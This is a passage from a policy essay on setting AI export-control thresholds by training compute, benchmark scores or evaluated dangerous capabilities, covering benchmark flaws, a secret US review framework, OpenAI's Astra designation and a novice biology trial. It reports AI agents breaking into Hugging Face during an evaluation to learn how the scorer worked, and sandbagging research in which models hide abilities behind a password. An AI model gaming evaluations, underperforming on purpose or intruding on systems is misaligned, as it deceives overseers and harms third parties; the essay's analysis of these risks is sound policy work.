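Published estimates of how fast such gains accumulate differ a lot. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed for a fixed result in image recognition had halved every 16 months, or fallen by a factor of about 1.7 a year. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that it halved about every eight months, a factor of nearly 3 a year. The margin of error on that estimate is five to fourteen months, or a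 factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the factor was about 4 a year.

Suppose that training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today, exactly the American threshold. If the compute required falls by a factor of 3 each year, it will be about 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, a reasonable guess for a fast case, it will be about 2.8 × 10^24.

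| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years | Time until it is below the EU's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 3.5 × 10^25 | 4.3 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 4 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |

Even at the slowest rate, a developer could therefore train a model with this ability almost immediately using less compute than the American threshold. The choice of rate matters more for the European threshold, which such a model would still exceed for one to four years.

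The table applies a single yearly rate of progress to every model and ability, a simplification that may exaggerate how soon small developers could catch up. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past gain came from a change in model design that helps far more at large scale than at small scale. They concluded that progress for small models had been much slower than assumed.

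Officials could lower the threshold every year, but the leading developers use more compute every year, so it would cover more and more ordinary models. The old MTOPS limit on computers would have had the same problem if governments had not kept raising it. Officials knew that limit had to rise as ordinary computers got faster. For AI models, they have a reason to lower the threshold, because the same abilities come to take less compute, and a reason to raise it, because ordinary models are getting larger.

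### Gains that hardly add to the total

The formula counts the main training run, but a developer can improve a model a great deal afterwards. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways of doing this, including giving a model tools, better instructions and further training. Most of these methods improved test results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning, where it was used, typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost.

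DeepSeek, for example, made R1 by training its V3 model further to reason at length before answering. It later put the cost of this extra training at $294,000, or about 147,000 chip-hours at its assumed price of $2 an hour. That is about 5% of the 2.79 million chip-hours used for V3. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, V3 scored 39% and R1 scored 80%.

A rule can count this extra training, as California's law does, but the total hardly changes. If each chip-hour did as much arithmetic as in the main run, R1's additional training took less than 2 × 10^23 operations. The American entry's fine-tuning allowance is about a hundred times that. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original compute, far more than the five per cent used for R1's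 additional training.

Users can also use more compute when they run a model, by letting it reason for longer or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimated that 10 to 100 times more compute per answer could often make up for about 10 times less in training. This works best when a computer can check the answers, as it can with exploits. In AISI's tests of network takeovers, the models were still improving when they reached the limit on text. No export rule based on training compute can account for this, because the buyer decides how long to run the model.

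A third method is *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written with the help of R1, to train several smaller models made by other companies. One with 32 billion weights scored 73% on the same mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained to reason by trial and error, without R1's answers, scored 47%. The distilled model benefited from R1's training, but the compute used to train R1 isn't counted in the smaller model's total.

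Distillation is a particular problem for export controls because the student model's developer does not need the teacher model's weights. The developer can collect the teacher's answers through an ordinary online account, and the Diffusion Rule deliberately did not restrict such access. New York's legislature recognized part of this problem in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Applying that clause requires knowing where a model's training data came from, which is harder to establish than how many chips a company rented.

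### Small biological models

In the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences could make it easier to develop weapons. But such models are usually small, and entry 4E091 had no lower threshold for them. The largest version of Evo 2, a DNA model released by the Arc Institute in California in 2025, has 40 billion weights and was trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens. That comes to 2.2 × 10^24 operations, about 2% of the entry's threshold.

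Even models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations can help design a working virus. The first Evo had 7 billion weights and took roughly 1.3 × 10^22 operations to train. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used versions of Evo and Evo 2, trained further for the purpose, to design complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses are harmless to people, and Evo's developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. The experiment also needed skilled biologists, and it does not show that such models can help design a weapon.

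In an older example from chemistry, described by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues in 2022, a small drug company changed its molecule-designing software to favor toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours on the company's own server, the software proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents. Nobody made the molecules, and making them would have been the difficult part, but designing them took very little computing.

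The 2023 executive order set a separate training compute threshold of 10^23 operations for biology models. Epoch AI's researchers found that xTrimoPGLM, a protein model developed in China, had exceeded this threshold by a factor of six. An American reporting rule could do little about a model developed there.

A lower threshold would also make compute much less attractive to regulators. By the same arithmetic, 10^23 operations cost about $140,000, which a well-funded university laboratory can afford. Officials would be dealing with academics and small companies, many of them working on vaccines or enzymes. They also could not tell from the number of operations whether a model had been trained on data from human viruses or from plants.

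### Military uses and harmless giants

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that a narrow focus on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has distorted the debate, and that compute thresholds are one result. Armed forces already use AI for surveillance and for selecting targets, with deadly consequences for civilians, and the personal data inside commercial models may help them do both. None of this requires a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

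A compute threshold designed for the largest models will miss smaller systems with military uses. Existing control list entries can cover some of these, such as purpose-built targeting systems, but neither training compute nor original purpose would identify a commercial model that an army has adapted for intelligence work.

Thresholds also cover large models that appear fairly harmless. Before releasing Llama 3.1 405B, Meta tested whether it helped people plan cyberattacks or chemical and biological attacks, and reported no significant benefit over using the internet without it. These were the developer's own tests, using 2024 methods, so they do not prove that the model is safe. But they do not suggest that it belongs in the special class of dangerous models where the European threshold puts it. Entry 4E091 also covered models other than language models, so a closed model that only generated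 video would have needed a licence if its developer had used enough compute.

A false alarm matters less if it only leads to another round of tests. If it triggers an export control with a presumption of denial, the developer can lose most of its foreign market for the weights.

### When the better model used less compute

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that GPT-5, though more capable, had probably taken less compute in total. It attributed this to OpenAI getting better returns from post-training than from a larger main training run, and being able to do post-training faster with a smaller model. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary because post-training would eventually need a lot of compute too.

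OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 a "medium" risk for chemical and biological weapons. As a precaution, it applied the safeguards it reserved for "high" capability to the reasoning version of GPT-5. If Epoch AI is right about how much compute the two models used, a threshold set between them would have controlled the model that OpenAI considered less dangerous and left the other uncontrolled.

OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so outsiders have to rely on estimates. For the leading closed models of 2026, there are not even good public estimates. Anthropic has not said how much compute it used for Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Mythos Preview, so nobody outside the company can tell whether any threshold would have separated the model that failed to take over AISI's test network from the one that succeeded. A government could require developers to report the figures in confidence,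 as the 2023 order did. Officials could then apply a threshold, but independent researchers still could not check whether it was set at the right level.

The number of models above each threshold is also growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. It also considers a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date, which would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That would suit a regulator with limited staff, but officials would need to know the size of the largest run, and a developer just below the threshold could be exempt because a competitor had trained a larger model.

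## Could a benchmark score be the threshold?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A threshold set in benchmark points would measure what a model can do, however the developer achieved it. The extra training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1, for example, added very little to the model's training compute but made a large difference to its test scores.

The American list entry for model weights used benchmarks only to exempt closed models weaker than the best published one. In June 2026 the Trump administration decided to use a secret benchmark of hacking ability to choose which new models the government asks to see before release.

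### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending government networks and critical infrastructure against hackers. Section 3, on new AI models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to produce a test and a procedure.

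The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order names no tasks and gives no number. It leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The phrase could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model has reached it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, and objects that one official writes the standard and applies it with no outside check.

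The procedure is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. They are the first outside customers to get the model, and may get it some time before the public does.

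Section 3 also says that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing or releasing a model. A high score therefore creates no legal duty under the order. This provision did not limit the government's existing powers under export law, which the Commerce Department used against two Anthropic models later that month.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to gaps that would open if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. The criteria are narrow in that the order mentions only cyber capabilities. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommend adding chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They also want the NSA to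 consider models that a company uses internally and never plans to release.

### The secret framework

The White House said it finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the document. Officials went through it with selected companies on 4 August. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from anonymous sources.

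According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the same day, a covered model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the company would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it. The framework excludes open models, even though nobody can recall their weights after release.

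A second Axios *Scoop* (September 2026) reported that companies could not scan or photograph the final document. One source described the definition as the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model, "you know what I mean". If these accounts are right, the NSA's benchmark may matter less than the order suggests, because a company has to decide that its model might be covered before the government can test it.

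The advocacy group Protect Democracy had asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August. It sued on 1 September, as Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that one is a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may have early access.

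The government's reasons include the exemption for classified national security information. This is a little surprising, because *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the report may have been wrong.

The framework apparently remained secret in early December 2026. White House officials met six companies on 3 December to discuss a separate voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) mentions no plan to publish the framework. Companies seem to be using it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company had submitted its new model, GPT-6 Astra, for review, and called the process "productive".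 Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### A European criterion and an American proposal

The EU AI Act also uses benchmarks, but sets no threshold score. The European Commission can decide that a model poses systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25 operations. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, its number of users, and its results on benchmarks and other evaluations. The list also includes how many tasks the model can do without further training, how easily it learns new ones, how independently it works, and what tools it can use.

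The annex names no benchmark. Officials can therefore ignore a bad test or adopt a better one without rewriting the law, but a developer cannot work out in advance what they will decide. That uncertainty may be acceptable for a designation that leads to further testing and reporting, but it would be much harder to justify for an export licence, which an exporter must get before sending anything.

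In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) propose a larger role for benchmarks. They argue that compute thresholds have drawn attention to the largest language models and away from small systems built for military tasks. They would define AI as weaponized if someone intentionally uses it to cause harm or gain a decisive advantage in conflict, if it is immediately capable of either, or if it materially helps someone else do either.

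They want government-backed laboratories to test for this capability continuously, using tasks close to the actual harm. In a chemical test, a model would try to design a new toxic molecule or find a workable way to make one, and the result would be scored for predicted toxicity, novelty and feasibility. A cyber test would measure how often and how quickly the model produced working exploits. A military test might involve recognising targets in degraded images. Each benchmark would specify its data, scoring, test conditions and hardware, as well as the limits of what its results show. Gupta and Reddie criticise an existing benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), for testing mainly what a model knows about weapons, because that knowledge may not translate into real-world help.

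Under this plan, a benchmark score could prompt a change to the control list's thresholds but would not be a threshold itself. If testing showed that a cluster of mid-range chips was enough to automate the discovery of software flaws, the Commerce Department would immediately update its technical thresholds. Exporters would still compare an ordinary number, such as a chip's TPP, with the list.

I think this is the most useful part of the proposal, because it gives officials a reason to choose one number over another. The auditors who examined the old computer limits found no such reason. But it might turn out that a dangerous task needs only common chips. Officials would then have to control a huge civilian trade or accept that hardware limits could not prevent the danger.

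The proposal also needs a capable testing body. Gupta and Reddie suggest the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

### Using a score as a legal line

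An export control list could cover any model that scores 50% or more on a named benchmark. The best-documented benchmarks test mathematics, programming and puzzle-solving, which are not dangerous in themselves. But these benchmarks have had problems that would also affect a test of hacking or weapons design.

Models can get too good for a benchmark. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A 50% threshold would have covered no models at launch and would probably soon cover every leading one.

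When ordinary computers overtook the MTOPS limit, officials raised it. They cannot do this for long with a benchmark, because no model can score more than 100%. Once several models are close to that, the test no longer separates them and officials need a new one. This problem has already arisen in AISI's hacking tests, where Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed nearly all of the longest tasks.

The FrontierMath problems also changed during those fourteen months. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers, Epoch released a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50. The corrections probably explain less than half of the rise in scores. But they could easily move a model from 45% to 55%, and its developer would then need an export licence for a model that had not changed.

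Errors can also make a high threshold impossible to reach honestly. SWE-bench Verified asks models to repair 500 real faults in software, and runs automatic checks on each repair. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark:

0.594 × 138 ≈ 82

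82 ÷ 500 ≈ 16%

A model could repair every fault correctly and still score about 84% if these checks rejected its repairs. If the legal threshold were 90%, the model would escape control because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI later audited a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and found faulty tasks in it too.

Chance also affects the score, especially on a short test. Suppose a model has a 55% chance of solving each task, independently of the others, and the threshold is 50%. On a test of 43 tasks, it would score below the threshold about a quarter of the time. A developer who could run the test five times and submit the lowest score would probably avoid control.

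| Number of tasks | Chance of scoring below 50% in one run | Chance in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 25% | 77% |
| 200 | 7% | 30% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 1% |

Officials can reduce this problem by using more tasks and requiring developers to report every run. This takes few resources for multiple-choice questions, but not for attacks on a simulated company network. AISI gave Mythos Preview only ten attempts at its 32-step network attack.

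### One model, several scores

A score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and manages what it can remember while working. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

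With a threshold of 80%, Astra would need a licence under one harness but not under the other. Officials could settle which score counts by naming a harness in the regulations, much as the Australia Group names methods for measuring spray droplets. But a buyer could use a different harness, and while an engineer can calculate a rocket's maximum range, nobody can calculate the score a model would get with the best possible harness.

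Scoring rules can make an even bigger difference. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule. METR did not consider these figures robust, and had already warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

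The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, as AISI calculated from METR's data, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. A legal threshold of 24 hours would exempt the model under one scoring rule and cover it under the other two. A regulation would therefore need to settle details that look minor, such as whether a run counts when the model passes by exploiting a loophole in the test.

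### Leaked questions and deliberate failure

Developers train models on text from the internet, which often includes published test questions. An OpenAI audit found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems during training. A model that has seen a question can repeat the answer from memory, so its score may overstate its ability. If an export rule used that score as its threshold, officials could end up controlling a fairly weak model.

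Some of the benchmarks that Gupta and Reddie suggest have this problem. Their example for cyber tests is the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of programs with known flaws, which current models have very probably seen. Continuous testing with new tasks would help, but each new set would have to be as hard as the last, or the legal threshold would change unintentionally.

Models may also try to learn about a test while taking it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR investigated in August and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked.

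An export threshold would also give developers a new reason to want low scores. Nvidia had to make the H20 chip slower to keep it just under the limit, but an AI developer might be able to lower a model's score on the official test without making the model less useful to customers.

Van der Weij and colleagues (2024), in *AI Sandbagging*, trained models to hide particular abilities unless the user supplied a password. The models also hid their knowledge on WMDP benchmark questions that had not been part of that training. They could still show this knowledge when given the password, so a low score was weak evidence of what a buyer with the password could get from them.

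There is no evidence that a developer has deliberately lowered a model's score to avoid an export control, and no government has used a benchmark score as the threshold for one. A company would also struggle to tell customers that it had the best model for security work while giving officials a mediocre score. But it could get a low score without hiding the model's abilities behind a password, either by putting little effort into the official test or by submitting an early version and improving the model later.

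### Should the test be public?

A published test lets a developer check its own model, as the rocket maker could check its payload and range. It also lets the developer train the model on the questions, or train it to fail them. A secret test is harder to prepare for, but the developer has to ask the government whether its model needs a licence.

For hacking, the case for secrecy is fairly strong. Bot Mutiny reports that the government refused to release the framework, claiming that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". A realistic test might use unpatched software flaws or techniques the NSA itself uses, and publishing those would directly help attackers. A secret threshold also prevents a developer from designing a model to score one point below it. If officials had kept the TPP limit secret, Nvidia could not have designed the H20 so precisely to stay under it.

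Secrecy also does less harm in a voluntary scheme. A developer that wrongly assumes its model is not covered has broken no law, whereas under export law the same mistake could lead to a penalty even if the developer acted in good faith. A secret threshold may be tolerable for an invitation to share a model with the government, but I don't see how it could work in a control list entry unless officials told each company when its model was covered.

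The arguments for secrecy apply mainly to the questions and perhaps to the pass mark. They are not reasons to withhold how a company applies, who decides, or how long a decision takes. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations accept that some details may have to stay confidential but ask the president for the framework's standards, requirements and structure. The signatories range from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They argue that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

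Some developers would probably learn more about a secret threshold than others. Suppose the threshold is between 0 and 100 points, and a developer has built a similar test. Each time the government tells the developer whether a model is covered, the developer learns whether the threshold is above or below that model's score. In the best case, each answer halves the remaining range, and five answers reduce it to about three points. Real tests are noisier, and a developer cannot produce a model with exactly the score it wants. Even so, a company that submits several models a year could gradually learn where the threshold is, which a newcomer would have no way of knowing.

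Secret tests are also harder to correct. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because it had access to the problems. If the NSA's benchmark has similar faults, few people could notice them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the tests. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Their review would take extra time but would provide a second opinion without making the questions public.

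### A public screen with classified tests behind it

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests a compromise modelled on older export controls. Governments published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that required a licence but kept their assessment methods secret. For AI, officials would publish a screen based on training compute or broad categories of capability, and update it as technology changed. A model that met its criteria would then go through classified tests.

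Developers would know from the screen when to contact the government, and the secret tests would be harder to train for. De Mooy also wants a fixed time limit, written reasons for each decision and a right of appeal. If the limit passed without a decision, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it.

This would clearly improve on a threshold that companies have to guess, but the time limit is more debatable. Theo Bearman, a colleague of Rosen and O'Brien, notes that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them, and says longer access could support more rigorous work. Automatic release after 30 days would protect developers from indefinite delay, but it would also allow the release of models that officials had not finished testing.

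De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to predict, before training ends, whether its model will face review. A developer can do this if the screen is based on training compute, but often can't if it is based on a capability. Anthropic could not have said halfway through training whether Mythos Preview would take over AISI's network. A capability screen would therefore have to wait for the finished model, while a compute screen would miss small models with dangerous abilities.

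A developer could also aim to keep its model just below the public screen, and the model would then never reach the secret tests. Officials could set the screen low enough that staying below it meant giving up a lot of ordinary ability, but they would then have to test many more harmless models. They would also need a way to call in a model below the screen for testing if users or researchers found it could do something dangerous.

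## Could a tested dangerous capability be the threshold?

The large AI developers have each described harms that they do not want their models to make easier, such as a novice producing a known biological weapon. Before releasing a model, they run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it could cause such harm or help someone else cause it. The threshold is a harm described in words. Many evaluations produce scores, but people decide from all the evidence, not from any single score, whether a model reaches the threshold.

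An export control list could work the same way. For example, an entry might cover any model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software without human help. Testers could then replace a leaked or faulty benchmark without changing the entry. But the exporter would no longer have a number to calculate, so somebody would have to judge whether a model has the capability.

### How OpenAI decides

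OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached the threshold.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of the company's own leaders. It can accept them or ask for more evidence, such as attempts by experts to misuse the model, laboratory studies or tests by outside organisations. The framework calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so the group may discount a high score from a bad test or be concerned despite a low score. The group only makes recommendations; senior management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

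### The developers' levels

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a Critical model creates a new kind of risk. OpenAI applies both levels to biology and chemistry, to cybersecurity, and to AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic has one level for known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, and another for novel ones, CB-2.

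| Level | What a model at this level can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or go through the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
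| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Significantly help more capable groups to make and use novel weapons that could do far more damage |

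Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each *critical capability level* as the minimum set of abilities the model would need to do so. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels. Flynn, King and Dragan's company post *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025, later updated) describes these as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner.

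The developers disagree on which harms to include. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. OpenAI has no High or Critical level for nuclear weapons, because it cannot fully study them outside a classified setting. A government that wanted to base export controls on these levels would have to define a nuclear level itself, presumably with help from its weapons laboratories.

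The levels also have a different purpose from an export control list. They are used to decide when a developer needs stronger safeguards, and they don't prevent a sale to a foreign customer. OpenAI requires those safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and also during development for a model at the Critical level.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company came to this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinions. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that the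 finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model. The company nevertheless paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

Twenty-five days later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, the test based on known flaws in Chrome. Mythos Preview had gained full control in 21 of its 41 cases, and Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while working on the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

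Experts then set Astra to work on a browser and an operating system that had both been hardened against attack. It found previously unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it combined the flaws into an attack that could run commands on the computer when the user opened a file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control.

This is strong evidence, but it does not exactly match the definition. The Critical level refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", while the post describes successful attacks on one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had more evidence that it did not publish. A model that can defeat two such well-protected products can probably defeat others, but concluding this takes expert judgement, and in this case the experts chose the stricter classification.

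OpenAI's next actions are more open to dispute. Under the 2025 framework, the company had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that the company had not yet specified its response to the Critical level. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI was still rewriting the document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

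OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August it restarted its largest training run, and in September it released Astra with limits on who could use its most advanced hacking abilities. In its September post, OpenAI says that safeguards for such a model must robustly prevent malicious use and quickly contain harmful actions by the model. It judges Astra's safeguards to be sufficient, but gives no figure that would have counted as insufficient.

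### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A computer can check whether an exploit works, but researchers have to observe novices working in a laboratory to find out whether a model helps them grow a virus.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The researchers had the developers' safety filters turned off so that refusals would not hide how much the models could help.

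Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

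Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance would produce.

The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. This gap just missed statistical significance, though it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

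Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also ran an unplanned analysis that combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success about a quarter less likely or more than two and a half times as likely. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%.

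The participants' records suggest why the benefit was so small. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes a novice may not notice. People who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, the AI group's opinion of the models fell, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

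### What the trial says about later models

The researchers chose these models for their high scores on biology benchmarks. The trial is therefore good evidence that such scores can exaggerate how much a model helps a beginner in a real laboratory.

The trial is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect, and if AI had tripled them, a 73% chance. By the standard formula, to have a 90% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part.

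The results are also weak evidence about the models of late 2026. For most of the trial, the best models available were Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. By the time Hong and colleagues published the results, in February 2026, Anthropic had replaced Opus 4 with Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make far fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, a task that was one of the models' main weaknesses in the trial. Novices are also likely to become better at using AI. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to the models and participants of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

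Other features of the trial made the work easier than a real attempt to produce a weapon. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them in one project. So even a large benefit in the trial would not have shown that a novice could make a biological weapon.

The trial comes close to testing OpenAI's High level, since it compares novices who have AI with novices who do not. But its result does not establish whether the models had reached that level, because OpenAI's definition requires "meaningful" help and its framework gives no way to tell whether 1.4 times is meaningful. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to GPT-5's reasoning version about two weeks before the trial ended, without waiting for an answer.

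### When a model fails the test

If a model breaks into a hardened browser, it clearly has the ability, but if it fails, the testers may not have tried hard enough. *Elicitation* is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, including finding good instructions, giving the model tools and letting it work for longer. OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses, on the strongest settings and with the best supporting software available. If it is going to release the weights, it may also train the model further for the test. Even so, in its framework OpenAI treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

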